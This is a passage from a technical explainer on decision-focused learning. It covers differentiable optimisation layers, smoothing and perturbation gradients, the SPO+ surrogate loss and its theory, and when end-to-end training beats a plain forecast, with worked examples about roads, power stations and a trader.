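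For the power stations, a change in ĉ₁ alone gives dw₁ + dν = −dĉ₁, dw₂ + dν = 0 and dw₁ + dw₂ = 0. The solution is dw₁ = −½dĉ₁ and dw₂ = ½dĉ₁, which matches the shift above. Suppose the true prices are (7, 5). At the plan (6, 4), one more unit from station 1 costs 7 + 6 = 13, and one more from station 2 costs 5 + 4 = 9. The gradient of the true cost with respect to ĉ₁ is therefore 13 × (−½) + 9 × ½ = −2. Because the gradient is negative, training raises ĉ₁, which moves production from station 1 to station 2, towards the best plan for the true prices, (4, 6).

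A smooth problem can still have flat stretches. If station 1 can produce at most 5.5 units, the plan is (5.5, 4.5), and a small change in either price does not change it. The gradient is then zero, as it was for the driver.

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, derived these equations for quadratic programs and packaged the solver as a neural network layer. They prove that the derivative exists for almost every input, provided that the objective curves upwards in every direction and no equality constraint repeats another. Training only needs the table of derivatives multiplied by the gradient of the loss, so their software computes that product without computing the full table. This requires solving one linear system, and the solver has already done most of the computation for it while finding the decision.

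The same equations also give gradients for the constraints. Amos and Kolter used these gradients to learn the rules of 4×4 Sudoku from 9,000 solved puzzles alone. Decision-focused learning seldom needs to learn the constraints, because the planner usually knows them.

OptNet requires a planner to rewrite the problem by hand in the standard quadratic form. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement by introducing a tool called cvxpylayers. The planner writes the problem in near-mathematical notation, and the software translates it into a cone program, a standard form that covers a wide range of convex problems. The calculation then has three steps: a linear map from the forecast to the standard form, the solver, and a linear map back to the original decision. The software differentiates each step and multiplies the derivatives.

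To keep the first map linear, the notation restricts how forecasts can enter the problem. For example, it does not allow the product of two forecasts, p₁p₂, but the user can add a variable s, require s = p₂ and write p₁s instead. Where the derivative does not exist, the software returns a least-squares approximation. The software also accepts linear programs, so a user can build a system that runs but learns nothing.

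An alternative is to unroll the solver, recording every step it takes and differentiating through them all. Mandi and colleagues note that this avoids deriving any conditions for an optimum, but the computer has to store the whole calculation. Unrolling doesn't remove zero gradients either, because the function it differentiates is just as flat.

### Scheduling electricity a day ahead

The best-known test of this approach is an experiment by Donti and colleagues, who used more than eight years of data from a real electricity grid. Each day an operator must choose how much power to generate in each of the next 24 hours, before knowing the demand. In the version they report, each unit of shortage carries a penalty of 50 and each unit of excess a penalty of 0.5. A squared term also penalises any mismatch, and generation can't change by more than 0.4 from one hour to the next.

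The forecaster was a neural network with two hidden layers. Its inputs were the previous day's demand and temperature, the next day's temperature forecast, and indicators for weekends, holidays and the time of year. It predicted average demand for each hour, and the optimiser modelled actual demand as a bell curve around that average. The resulting expected cost is smooth but not quadratic. Donti and colleagues therefore replaced it with a quadratic approximation, solved that, made a new approximation at the solution, and repeated until the schedule converged. They then applied the KKT equations to the last approximation.

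Three networks were trained on seven years of data and tested on the following 1.75 years, with ten runs of each. The plain network minimised squared error. The weighted network did the same but gave extra weight to training examples that had led to costly schedules. The decision-focused network started from the plain network and then adjusted its parameters to lower the cost of the schedules. The plain network had the smallest forecast errors, but the decision-focused network's schedules cost 38.6% less. They also cost 8.6% less than the weighted network's, although the weighted network's results varied greatly between runs.

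The smaller figure better shows how much differentiating the optimiser adds, since simple weighting already captured much of the benefit. The larger one probably also reflects a poor description of uncertainty. With shortages costing 100 times as much as excess, the newsvendor rule gives a schedule near the 99th percentile of demand, before accounting for the squared term and the limit on changes. A bell curve with the same width every day can misplace that percentile even if the average is right. Donti and colleagues knew that the bell curve was wrong and kept it because it is common and convenient. Decision-focused training could compensate by shifting the forecast average. A two-stage forecaster with a more realistic distribution might have recovered some of those savings, but the experiment did not include one.

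Their other two experiments had more mixed results. In one, a simulated stock-ordering problem, ordinary training for accuracy gave the cheapest orders when demand depended linearly on the features and the model was also linear. When they made the relationship nonlinear but kept the linear model, decision-focused training did much better.

The remaining experiment used six years of electricity prices to decide when to charge and discharge a large battery. The decision-focused network had the better average in all four settings, by between 2% and 102%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Its results also varied less: in one setting, its loss over ten runs was 95.9 ± 29.8, compared with 131 ± 145 for the plain network. Prices in this market spike unpredictably, and Donti and colleagues suggest that their method learned to hedge against the spikes.

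*End-to-End Stochastic Optimization with Energy-Based Model* (2022) returned to the generator-scheduling task, replaced the differentiated solver with an explicit function that scores possible schedules, and reported that this function was an effective substitute. So the KKT equations are only one way to get a gradient, even for smooth problems.

### Adding curvature to a linear problem

The driver's problem has no curvature. In the KKT equations, this means that Q is zero. The equations then either return dw = 0 or, at a tie, have no unique solution. Wilder and colleagues deal with this by adding a small quadratic term during training. Written for costs, their version is to minimise

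ĉᵀw + γ‖w‖²

where γ sets the strength of the smoothing. The answer to this problem is the allowed point closest to −ĉ/(2γ). As the forecast changes, that target moves continuously, so the closest allowed point does too.

The two roads with costs of 1.5 and ĉ show the effect. Let w now be the share of traffic on road B. The cost of a split is 1.5(1 − w) + ĉw, which is (ĉ − 1.5)w plus a constant. Adding a penalty for uneven splits gives the smoothed problem: choose w between 0 and 1 to minimise

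(ĉ − 1.5)w + (γ/2)(w − ½)²

For two roads, this is the same kind of penalty as above, with γ on a different scale. Setting the slope to zero gives w = ½ − (ĉ − 1.5)/γ, as long as this value lies between 0 and 1.

At x = 1 in the earlier example, the least-squares line forecast a cost of 2 for road B, but the true cost was 1. With γ = 2, the smoothed problem assigns a share of w = 0.25 to road B, and dw/dĉ = −1/γ = −0.5. The true cost changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for each unit of w. Multiplying these two rates gives a cost gradient of 0.25 with respect to ĉ. Because the gradient is positive, training lowers ĉ, and once ĉ is low enough, the driver takes road B, which is cheaper.

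With γ = 0.5, the formula gives w = −0.5, but the share can't be negative, so it stops at 0. A small change in ĉ leaves it there, so the gradient is zero again. Wilder and colleagues prove that the derivative almost always exists in a smoothed linear program, and it does exist here, but its value is zero.

| γ | Share on road B when ĉ = 2 | Gradient of the true cost | Extra cost of the smoothed split when ĉ = 1, a perfect forecast |
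|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

Stronger smoothing therefore gives a nonzero gradient over a wider range of forecasts, but makes the smoothed problem less faithful to the original. With γ = 0.5, the smoothed problem gives the right answer for a perfect forecast, but its gradient is nonzero only when the forecast is between 1.25 and 1.75. With γ = 2, that range widens to between 0.5 and 2.5, but even with a perfect forecast, a quarter of the traffic takes the wrong road. Very strong smoothing makes the answer inaccurate and the gradient too small to be useful, because the split barely responds to the forecast.

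Smoothing also encourages exaggerated forecasts. With γ = 2 and a true cost of 1, training lowers the forecast past 1 to 0.5, where the smoothed problem puts all the traffic on road B. This does no harm on its own, since the optimiser picks road B for either number once the penalty is removed. But if a model uses the same few parameters to forecast many days, exaggerating on one day may lead to worse decisions on other days.

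Wilder and colleagues show that, measured under the same costs, the smoothed plan is worse than the best plan by at most γD, where D is the squared diameter of the allowed region. After training, they set γ to zero so that the real decisions come from the original problem. For an integer program, they also drop the whole-number requirement during training. According to Mandi and colleagues, later work tightened this approximation by adding constraints that cut away fractional solutions, but the software has to search for those constraints again for every training example.

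Wilder and colleagues tested the linear version on a matching problem built from 2,708 scientific papers. They divided the papers into 27 groups of 100 and split each group into two sides. The model predicted from the words in the papers which ones cited each other, and the optimiser then paired papers across the two sides. The score was the number of pairs with a real citation. Over 30 random splits of the data, a two-layer network averaged 6.15 with decision-focused training and 3.49 with ordinary training, while a random forest averaged 3.66. A usable gradient was little help to a one-layer network, which was too simple for the task. It averaged 2.50 with decision-focused training and 2.99 without it, about as good as random pairing at 2.45.

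Other penalties avoid the hard stop at 0 and 1. With an entropy penalty of strength τ, the share on road B becomes

w = 1 / (1 + exp((ĉ − 1.5)/τ))

which never quite reaches either end. The gradient is never exactly zero, but it can become negligible. For ĉ = 2, dw/dĉ is about −0.39 with τ = 0.5 and about −0.0009 with τ = 0.05. Mandi and colleagues also describe a logarithmic penalty that keeps the decision away from the edges of the allowed region. Many solvers already use such a penalty internally and reduce it step by step, so stopping them early gives a smoothed answer without setting up a separate problem.

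### Running the solver on altered forecasts

Adding a penalty changes the optimisation problem, and a company's existing solver may not work on the new one. A route planner, for instance, may rely on a fast shortest-path algorithm that can't handle a quadratic term. Perturbation methods avoid this by changing only the numbers that go into the problem.

The simplest is the black-box method of Pogančić and colleagues. For each training example it works as follows:

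1. Run the solver on the forecast ĉ and record the decision w\*(ĉ).
2. Find g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the decision. For regret, this is the true cost vector c.
3. Run the solver again on ĉ + δg, where δ is a step size, to get a second decision.
4. Subtract the first decision from the second, divide by δ, and use the result as the gradient for ĉ.

On the wet Monday the forecast is (30, 26) and g is (30, 40). With δ = 1, the second run uses the costs (60, 66) and returns the ring road. The gradient is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), so training raises the forecast for the town road, as it should. With δ = 0.1, the second run uses (33, 30) and still returns the town road, so the gradient is zero. The second run switches to the ring road only when δ is above 0.4. Above 0.4, a larger δ makes the gradient smaller, because the difference between the two answers is divided by δ.

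This procedure connects the flat steps of the loss with sloping lines and uses their slope as the gradient. *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization* (2021) notes that the gradient of this replacement loss is exact and takes only one additional run of the solver. The objective must be linear in the forecast costs, but the constraints can take any form. Mandi and colleagues describe a later variant that skips the additional run and uses −g as the gradient. This variant can make training unstable in linear problems, so its inventors rescale the forecast to a fixed length.

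Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, use random noise instead of one deliberate step. They add noise to the forecast many times, solve the problem each time and average the decisions. Suppose the forecast for the town road is 26 minutes and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The noisy forecast exceeds 30 minutes about 16% of the time, so the average decision is roughly (0.16, 0.84). The 16% share rises gradually as the forecast rises. One more minute on the forecast would lower the average travel time by about 0.6 minutes, which gives training a direction in which to adjust the forecast.

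The computer can estimate this slope without access to the solver's internal workings. With bell-curve noise, it multiplies each answer by the noise that produced it, averages the products and divides by the size of the noise. If the solver tends to choose the ring road when the noise raises the town road's time, the estimate shows that a higher forecast for the town road makes the ring road a more likely choice.

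The size of the noise plays the same role as γ. With a standard deviation of 1 minute, the noisy forecast would exceed 30 minutes only about three times in 100,000 draws, so a few hundred runs of the solver would almost certainly include no such draw. With a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the average decision is close to an even split and the slope falls to about 0.2. Mandi and colleagues note that weak noise makes the estimated gradient erratic. They also mention a version that multiplies the costs by random factors, for problems such as shortest paths where negative costs would make no sense.

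Noise and penalties can produce the same smoothing. If the noise on the two roads follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the chance of choosing road B exactly equals road B's share under the entropy penalty. In larger problems the match is usually only approximate.

Implicit maximum likelihood estimation combines the two perturbation methods. It adds the same random noise to both forecasts in the black-box method, compares the two answers, and can average over many draws. In the driver's case, a step of δ = 0.1 was too small to change the answer. With noise of 4 minutes on the town road, the same step changes the answer in about 7% of the draws, so the average gradient is no longer zero. Minervini, Franceschi and Niepert (2022) say in *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models* that the method, which they introduced a year earlier, beat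 several alternatives and gave less erratic gradients. Their newer version sets δ automatically by comparing the size of the forecast with the size of g, so users don't have to find δ by trial and error.

### Training without a local gradient

Another approach replaces regret with a loss that is easier to optimise, as SPO+ does. Liu lists several recent losses of this kind, along with a method by Schneider and Kuhn that uses a radial projection to deal with zero gradients in neural networks.

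Some models need no gradient. A decision tree grows by trying different ways to split the data and keeping the best, so it can score each split directly by regret. Neural networks have too many parameters for simple trial and error, but recent work makes the search more efficient. *PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026) changes the forecaster's parameters instead of the forecast. It tries a set of nearby forecasters on the same batch of past days, records what their decisions would actually have cost, and moves the parameters towards those of the forecasters with lower costs.

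Suppose the driver's one-parameter forecaster starts at θ = 2. The method might try θ = 1 and θ = 3, which forecast 23 and 29 minutes for the town road. Both lead to a 40-minute trip, so the two directions cancel out and θ stays the same. If it tries θ = 0 and θ = 4 instead, the trips take 40 and 30 minutes. The method weights each direction in proportion to exp(−trip time/ε), where a smaller ε favours the shorter trip more strongly. With ε = 10, the weights are 27% and 73%. With a step length of 2, θ rises by 2 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about 0.92. The new forecast is 28.8 minutes, still too low to change the route, but a second round raises it to 31.5 and the driver takes the ring road.

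Nguyen and colleagues prove general versions of both effects. For a forecaster whose predictions are linear in its parameters, they calculate how far a trial must reach before any decision changes. They also show that a trial can reach a lower-cost decision even when the next update is too small to do so. Their method doesn't require a differentiable solver. It also doesn't require a record of the best decisions in hindsight, because subtracting the same reference cost from every trial leaves the weights unchanged. The method works with approximate solvers, and with forecasts that enter the constraints if the planner can assign a cost to an infeasible plan. They report strong results on standard benchmarks and competitive ones on practical problems.

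The number of trials grows with the number of parameters the method searches, and every trial requires solving the problem for each day in the batch. Nguyen and colleagues therefore search only a limited set of directions for large networks. Their convergence guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the cost, so the user still has to choose a trial distance long enough to reach a border where the best decision changes, but short enough that the results still apply to the current forecaster.

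## Can an easier loss replace the decision loss in training?

Yes, and it often works well. A surrogate loss leaves the solver as it is and replaces regret with a function that has a useful slope. The best known is SPO+, which *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) describes as one of the first and most widely used for problems with a linear objective. Its main advantage is that it is convex, or bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a false low point. But the proofs that minimising SPO+ also minimises regret assume a forecaster flexible enough to match the truth, and decision-focused learning has most to offer when the forecaster is too simple for that. Newer losses have a guarantee for that case but are not convex.

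### From regret to SPO+

Elmachtoub and Grigas start from regret and replace it with something slightly larger at each step. Write z(c) for the lowest possible total under costs c, so that regret is cᵀw\*(ĉ) − z(c). Adding and subtracting αĉᵀw\*(ĉ), where α is any positive number, changes nothing:

regret = (c − αĉ)ᵀw\*(ĉ) + αz(ĉ) − z(c)

Three changes then lead to SPO+:

1. In the first term, replace w\*(ĉ) with whichever allowed decision makes that term largest. The term becomes max over w of (c − αĉ)ᵀw.
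2. Set α to 2.
3. Replace z(ĉ) with ĉᵀw\*(c), the forecast cost of the best decision in hindsight. This can't be lower than z(ĉ), which is the lowest forecast cost of any decision.

The result is

SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w of (c − 2ĉ)ᵀw + 2ĉᵀw\*(c) − cᵀw\*(c)

and it is never below regret.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that the bound from the first change never rises as α grows, and that for a linear program it equals regret once α is large enough. Because α only multiplies the forecast, a model can get the same effect by making larger forecasts, so fixing α at 2 just sets the scale. If the costs are symmetric, the average loss with α = 2 is lowest when the forecast equals the average costs, whereas with α = 1 it would be lowest at twice the average. Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, leave the factor out because a linear forecaster can absorb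 it into its coefficients.

The third change makes the function convex. As the forecast varies, z(ĉ) is the minimum of many straight-line functions, which bends downwards, whereas ĉᵀw\*(c) is a single straight line. The maximum in the first term bends upwards, so the sum does too. If the forecaster is linear, the loss is also convex in its parameters, and for a linear program Elmachtoub and Grigas can write the entire training problem as one larger linear program. Minimising regret itself is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. With a neural network, the loss is no longer convex in the parameters, because the forecasts are not linear in them.

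### What SPO+ does to a forecast

In the earlier example with roads A and B, the true costs at x = 1 were 1 for road B and 1.5 for road A. The least-squares line forecast 2 for road B. With road B listed first, c = (1, 1.5) and ĉ = (2, 1.5), so the driver takes road A and the regret is 0.5.

For SPO+, c − 2ĉ = (−3, −1.5), whose larger entry is −1.5. Road B is the best choice in hindsight, so 2ĉᵀw\*(c) = 4 and cᵀw\*(c) = 1. The loss is −1.5 + 4 − 1 = 1.5, three times the regret.

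Because the function has kinks, training uses a subgradient, which plays the role of the gradient where no unique slope exists:

2(w\*(c) − w\*(2ĉ − c))

Here 2ĉ − c = (3, 1.5), which makes road A cheaper. The subgradient is 2 × ((1, 0) − (0, 1)) = (2, −2), so training lowers road B's forecast and raises road A's. If training could adjust the forecasts directly, with a step size of 0.1, they would move to (1.8, 1.7) and then to (1.6, 1.9), at which point the driver would take road B. The gradient of regret at the starting point was zero.

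The vector 2ĉ − c can be read as an exaggerated forecast with twice the error of ĉ. SPO+ is how much worse the hindsight decision would be than the best decision if those exaggerated costs were real. It is therefore zero only if the hindsight decision would stay optimal after the error doubled.

A forecast can lead to the right decision and still fail this test. With ĉ = (1.4, 1.5) the driver correctly takes road B, but 2ĉ − c = (1.8, 1.5) favours road A, and SPO+ is 0.3. For two roads, the loss reaches zero once the forecast difference in the right direction is at least half the true difference, here 0.25. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that in the simplest yes-or-no problem SPO+ reduces, up to scaling, to the hinge loss used in support vector machines, a classic method for sorting cases into two classes with a margin between them.

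The margin makes SPO+ sensitive to the scale of the forecasts, unlike regret. Multiplying (1.4, 1.5) by 2.5 gives (3.5, 3.75), which leads to the same decision but has an SPO+ of zero. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) analyses the extremes. If the forecasts are tiny compared with the true costs, 2ĉ − c is close to −c, and the subgradient no longer depends on the forecast. If the forecasts are huge, 2ĉ − c is close to 2ĉ, and training only teaches the model to imitate the hindsight decisions.

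Training takes a modest amount of computation by the standards of the field. The hindsight decisions w\*(c) don't depend on the forecaster, so a program can compute them once and store them. After that, each training example needs one solver call per pass, to find w\*(2ĉ − c). The solver can be any program that handles a linear objective, including one for whole-number decisions.

### When minimising SPO+ also minimises regret

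Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that the two goals coincide under four conditions on the costs that can occur for given features:

- every cost vector is possible, with a probability density above zero everywhere
- the distribution is symmetric about its average
- the average costs have a single best decision
- there is more than one allowed decision

The forecaster must also be able to output any cost vector for any features, and the result applies to the true distribution, not a finite sample. Under these conditions, the average costs are the only forecast that minimises expected SPO+, and they minimise expected regret too. Statisticians call this property Fisher consistency.

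The main step of the proof uses the fact that the subgradient must average to zero at the minimum, so the average of w\*(c) must equal the average of w\*(2ĉ − c). If ĉ is the average cost vector, then 2ĉ − c is c reflected through its average. By symmetry, the reflected costs have the same distribution as the originals, so the two averages of w\* are equal.

Travel times are rarely symmetric, and SPO+ can then favour the wrong road. Suppose the town road takes 25 minutes on 60% of days and 45 minutes on the rest, and the features can't tell these days apart. Its average is 33 minutes, so the driver should take the 30-minute ring road. But expected SPO+ is lowest when the forecast for the town road is 27.5 minutes (8, against 10.2 for the correct average), and with that forecast the driver would take the town road. This happens because, over a wide range of forecasts, the slope of the average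 loss depends only on how often each road is faster, not on how much faster it is. The town road is 5 minutes faster on most days but 15 minutes slower on the rest. Adding a little smooth noise to the times would not fix SPO+ here, whereas squared error would have found the correct average.

Symmetry isn't enough either. In the earlier case where the town road took 20 or 45 minutes with equal probability, expected SPO+ is 12.5 for every forecast between 25 and 37.5 minutes. A forecast of 26, which leads to the wrong road, therefore scores the same as the correct 32.5.

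Training on finite data only ever gets close to the minimum, so Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, asked how close the average SPO+ loss must get to its lowest possible value to guarantee that regret is within ε of its own lowest possible value. To rule out cases like the 20-or-45 road, they also require the density of the costs to be at least some fixed fraction of a bell curve. Their own counterexample is similar to the road example, with costs concentrated in two narrow peaks.

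For a region with flat sides and corners, as in a linear program, the excess SPO+ loss must shrink roughly in proportion to ε², so halving the guaranteed regret requires cutting the excess loss to about a quarter. For a region with a smoothly curved boundary, such as the set of investment portfolios that meet a diversity requirement, it must shrink only in proportion to ε. With n records, the bounds on excess regret fall as n^(−1/4) for a linear program and n^(−1/2) for a curved region, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data in the first case and four times as much in the second. Liu and Grigas note that squared error already has a rate of n^(−1/2) for linear programs, and leave open whether SPO+ can match it.

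These results describe how errors shrink, but they are unsuitable for planning data collection because one factor in the bound for linear programs falls exponentially with the number of unknown costs. With 40 unknown costs, that factor is below 10⁻²⁵.

### The gap when the model is too simple

None of this is a reason to prefer SPO+ to squared error, which also has its minimum at the average costs and doesn't need symmetry. Elmachtoub and Grigas acknowledge this and argue for SPO+ from its derivation and from experiments. Liu and Grigas's data requirements also depend on the assumption that the family of models contains the true average costs.

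With a misspecified family, the forecaster can no longer adjust each forecast separately. Changing a straight line to improve the forecast at one value of x may worsen it at another, and SPO+ and regret can weight these two changes differently. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026), which studies a robust version of SPO+, makes the general point that with a restricted family the minimiser of a convex surrogate need not be close to the minimiser of regret.

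The four-point example with roads A and B shows this. The crude line ŷ = x led to the right road every time, while the least-squares line ŷ = 3x − 1 led to the wrong one at x = 1. Yet the average SPO+ loss is 1.5 for the crude line and 0.375 for the least-squares line. At x = 3, where the true cost is 9, the crude line's forecast of 3 leads to the right road but falls far short of the margin SPO+ requires. If these were the only two forecasters, training on SPO+ would select the one that leads to worse decisions.

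SPO+ does well here when all straight lines are available. The line ŷ = 2.2x − 1.2 has zero SPO+ loss, so it gives the correct decision at every point, and it stays closer to the data than ŷ = x. SPO+ probably succeeds in this way in many practical problems, but the consistency theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Losses that stay closer to regret

*Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (Gupta and Huang, 2024) bases its perturbation-gradient losses on the fact that the true cost of a decision can be written as a slope. Adding a small multiple λ of the true costs c to the forecast ĉ raises the lowest total z by λ times the true cost of the best plan, as long as that plan stays the same. The rate at which z(ĉ + λc) rises at λ = 0 is therefore cᵀw\*(ĉ), the part of regret that depends on the forecast.

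That slope still jumps when the decision changes, so Gupta and Huang measure it over a step of size h:

- backward loss: (z(ĉ) − z(ĉ − hc)) / h
- central loss: (z(ĉ + hc) − z(ĉ − hc)) / 2h

The gradient of the backward loss is (w\*(ĉ) − w\*(ĉ − hc)) / h, which takes two solver calls to compute. Using a forward step instead would give the black-box method of Pogančić and colleagues. Gupta and Huang point out that the forward version underestimates the cost of a decision, and that h should be small according to their theory, whereas Pogančić and colleagues recommended a large h.

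In the table, the true costs are again 1 for road B and 1.5 for road A, h = 0.4, and only the forecast for road B varies. The table shows the backward and central losses minus the lowest possible cost, 1, so that they are comparable with regret.

| Forecast for road B | Regret | SPO+ | Backward loss | Central loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
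| 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SPO+ keeps growing as the forecast gets worse, even though the driver never loses more than 0.5. A few very bad forecasts can therefore dominate training, much as they can with squared error. The perturbation-gradient losses level off where regret does and replace its jump with a ramp. But a badly wrong forecast falls on a level stretch and produces no gradient, so training has to rely on days whose forecasts fall on the ramp.

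Gupta and Huang prove a guarantee that holds even when the model family does not contain the true model, which they believe is the first such guarantee for a loss of this kind. If h shrinks suitably as data accumulate, the regret of the model that minimises the backward loss approaches that of the best model in the family. For linear programs, this gap in regret falls as n^(−1/2). The guarantee requires forecasts to be smoothly spread out, which excludes a model that outputs only a few distinct values.

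The guarantee also assumes that training finds the lowest point of a non-convex loss, which is NP-hard in the worst case. Gupta and Huang reply that simple gradient methods usually do well enough, and that a neural network makes even SPO+ non-convex.

Their main experiment has a single yes-or-no decision. The average cost of saying yes is 2 − 4x up to x = 0.55 and stays at −0.2 from there to x = 2, so the right answer is yes whenever x is above 0.5. The forecasting model is a straight line, and any falling line that crosses zero at 0.5 would give the right decision for every x. A line fitted by least squares to unlimited data would instead cross zero at about 1.14, because it also has to fit the flat stretch, and would forgo about 40% of the possible gain.

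Gupta and Huang ran 100 trials with strongly skewed noise. As the amount of data grew, only the perturbation-gradient losses brought regret down towards that of the best line. Misspecification harmed SPO+ nearly as much as it harmed squared error, and making the noise symmetric did not solve the problem. When they made the true relationship linear, every method had a relative regret below 0.6% with only 20 records.

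The comparison was slightly uneven because the perturbation-gradient runs started from the SPO+ solution and Gupta and Huang tuned h on separate data. This is unlikely to explain the result. SPO+ is convex with a linear forecaster, so more training would only lead to the same wrong line. But the example is built to expose this weakness. On a standard shortest-path test, the new losses did about as well as SPO+, and they did clearly better only when Gupta and Huang hid two good routes among poor ones.

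### What the records must contain

SPO+ and the perturbation-gradient losses both need the true cost of every option on every past day. Some organisations know only what an experienced planner decided. A dispatcher's log, for example, may list the chosen routes but not the travel times.

The perturbed Fenchel–Young loss of Berthet and colleagues works with such a log. Its gradient is the recorded decision minus the average decision under random noise. *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs* (2026) sets out a version of this for maximisation. On the wet Monday, with a forecast of (30, 26) and noise of 4 minutes on the town road, the average decision was about (0.16, 0.84). If the dispatcher chose the ring road, the gradient is (0.84, −0.84), and training raises the forecast for the town road.

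The gradient would be the same whether the town road took 31 minutes that day or 60. SPO+ has a margin that differs between the two cases, so it reaches zero at a forecast of 30.5 minutes in the first and 45 in the second. A model that learns only from decisions also copies the dispatcher's mistakes, though it can cope with some inconsistency. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025), which infers a planner's objective from observed decisions, reports lower regret than competing methods when those decisions were noisy.

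The software library *PyEPO* (Tang and Khalil, 2022) implements SPO+ and the perturbed Fenchel–Young loss. The following requirements come from the formulas above and the inputs its documentation lists for each loss.

| Loss | Needed for each past day, besides the features | Solver calls per example in each pass |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | True costs | None |
| SPO+ | True costs and the best decision in hindsight | One |
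| Perturbation-gradient | True costs | Two |
| Perturbed Fenchel–Young | A good decision | One per random draw |

Other losses avoid most solver calls by comparing the forecast costs of stored plans.

Often the records fall between these cases. A taxi firm may know how long each trip took in total, but not the time on each street or on the routes its drivers didn't take. *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Hu, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) adapts SPO+ to such records. The simplest version first fits a model of street times so that the times along each route add up to the recorded total, then uses the model's estimates in SPO+ in place of the true costs. This works because routes overlap, so enough different trips reveal the average times needed to choose a route. It fails if drivers chose their routes using information missing from the records. For instance, if they avoided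 a road whenever the radio reported an accident there, the data would make that road look faster than it is.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated grid of 40 streets with 1,600 recorded trips. The forecaster used to choose routes was too simple, lacking two terms of the true relationship. With ordinary two-stage training, its regret was 8.34% of the best achievable cost. With SPO+ and a first model that could represent the true street times, regret fell to 0.54%, but it was 7.41% when the first model lacked the same two terms. Hu and colleagues recommend a flexible model for estimating the missing costs, even if the forecaster used for decisions has to stay simple.

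## When does theory favour end-to-end training, and when the plain forecast?

Theory favours the plain forecast when the model is close enough to the truth that most of its error comes from sampling noise, and decision-focused learning when the model's own shortcomings matter more. More data reduces the noise but not the shortcomings of a fixed model, so with a larger dataset the model must be closer to the truth for theory to favour the plain forecast.

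Early papers on decision-focused learning concentrated on models too simple to represent the truth. In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) studied models that can represent it, and found that least squares followed by optimisation can reach low regret much faster than minimising regret directly. They call this surprising because least squares ignores the decision.

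### A trader with one signal

Their simplest example has one feature and one decision, and can be described as a trader's choice. Each day the trader must buy or sell one share, whose price then changes by Y. Buying earns Y and selling earns −Y. Before choosing, the trader sees a signal x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The price change is x plus bell-curve noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so the trader should buy when x is positive and sell when it is negative.

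The forecaster uses a straight line with the correct slope of 1, but has to learn the point θ where the line crosses zero. It forecasts x − θ, and the true value of θ is 0. If it learns θ = 0.2, the trader sells whenever x lies between 0 and 0.2, and loses 2x on average each time compared with buying. Averaged over all days, the regret is θ²/2, which is 0.02 here.

Least squares estimates θ by averaging x − y over the past records, where y is the recorded price change. With n records, the estimate's variance is σ²/n, so the average regret is σ²/(2n). For σ = 1 and 100 records, this is 0.005, or 1% of the 0.5 a day that a trader with the right threshold would earn.

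The alternative, the direct method, is to pick the θ whose trades would have earned the most on the same records. This is decision-focused learning with no surrogate loss. Its regret is harder to calculate, so Hu and colleagues simulated both methods 500 times at each of many sample sizes from 32 to 2,048, with σ = 1. When regret was plotted against sample size on logarithmic axes, the slope was −1.02 for least squares and −0.669 for the direct method. At those rates, cutting regret to a tenth takes about ten times as much data with least squares and about 31 times with the direct method.

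### What regret throws away

Suppose one record has a signal of 0.9 and a price rise of 0.7. Least squares uses the difference of 0.2 as a noisy measurement of θ, so this record is as useful as any other. For the direct method, the record shows only that buying was right at a signal of 0.9. Thresholds of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 would all have led to buying, so the record doesn't help to choose between them.

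Only records with signals near zero help locate the threshold, and on those records the price change is nearly all noise. That noise is enough to explain the slope. A threshold of 0 and a slightly higher threshold θ lead to different trades only when the signal lies between them, which happens on about nθ/2 records. The price changes on those records add up to nθ²/4 on average, with noise of about σ√(nθ/2), so the difference can't be detected until θ is of the order of n^(−1/3). The direct method therefore makes errors of about that size in its threshold, and its regret, which depends on θ², falls as n^(−2/3).

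Without noise, least squares finds θ exactly from one record. The direct method still can't distinguish between thresholds that lie between two neighbouring signals, so its regret falls only as 1/n².

Least squares can use distant records because it assumes that the same line holds everywhere. If the line bends at high signals, a record at 0.9 is misleading about where the line crosses zero, and ignoring it helps the direct method. Liu makes the general point that the step from forecast to decision filters out much of the information in the data, which helps learning when the model is misspecified and slows it down when the model is well-specified. The earlier advice to collect records near the point where the decision changes therefore applies less if the trader's model is right, because a record from anywhere is then equally useful.

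### Near ties set the speed

Hu and colleagues find no real difference between the methods when the model is well-specified and nothing more is known about the problem. They prove that the regret of each method falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. For the two-stage method, this follows because regret is at most the forecast error times the diameter of the allowed region, as described earlier, and the forecast error falls as n^(−1/2).

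But that ceiling is calculated as if every forecast error changed the decision. An error of size e can change the decision only when the best and next-best plans are within roughly e of each other, and the regret from choosing wrongly is then only about e. If the chance of such a near tie is proportional to e^α, the average regret is proportional to e^α × e. Replacing e with n^(−1/2) gives a regret of n^(−(1+α)/2).

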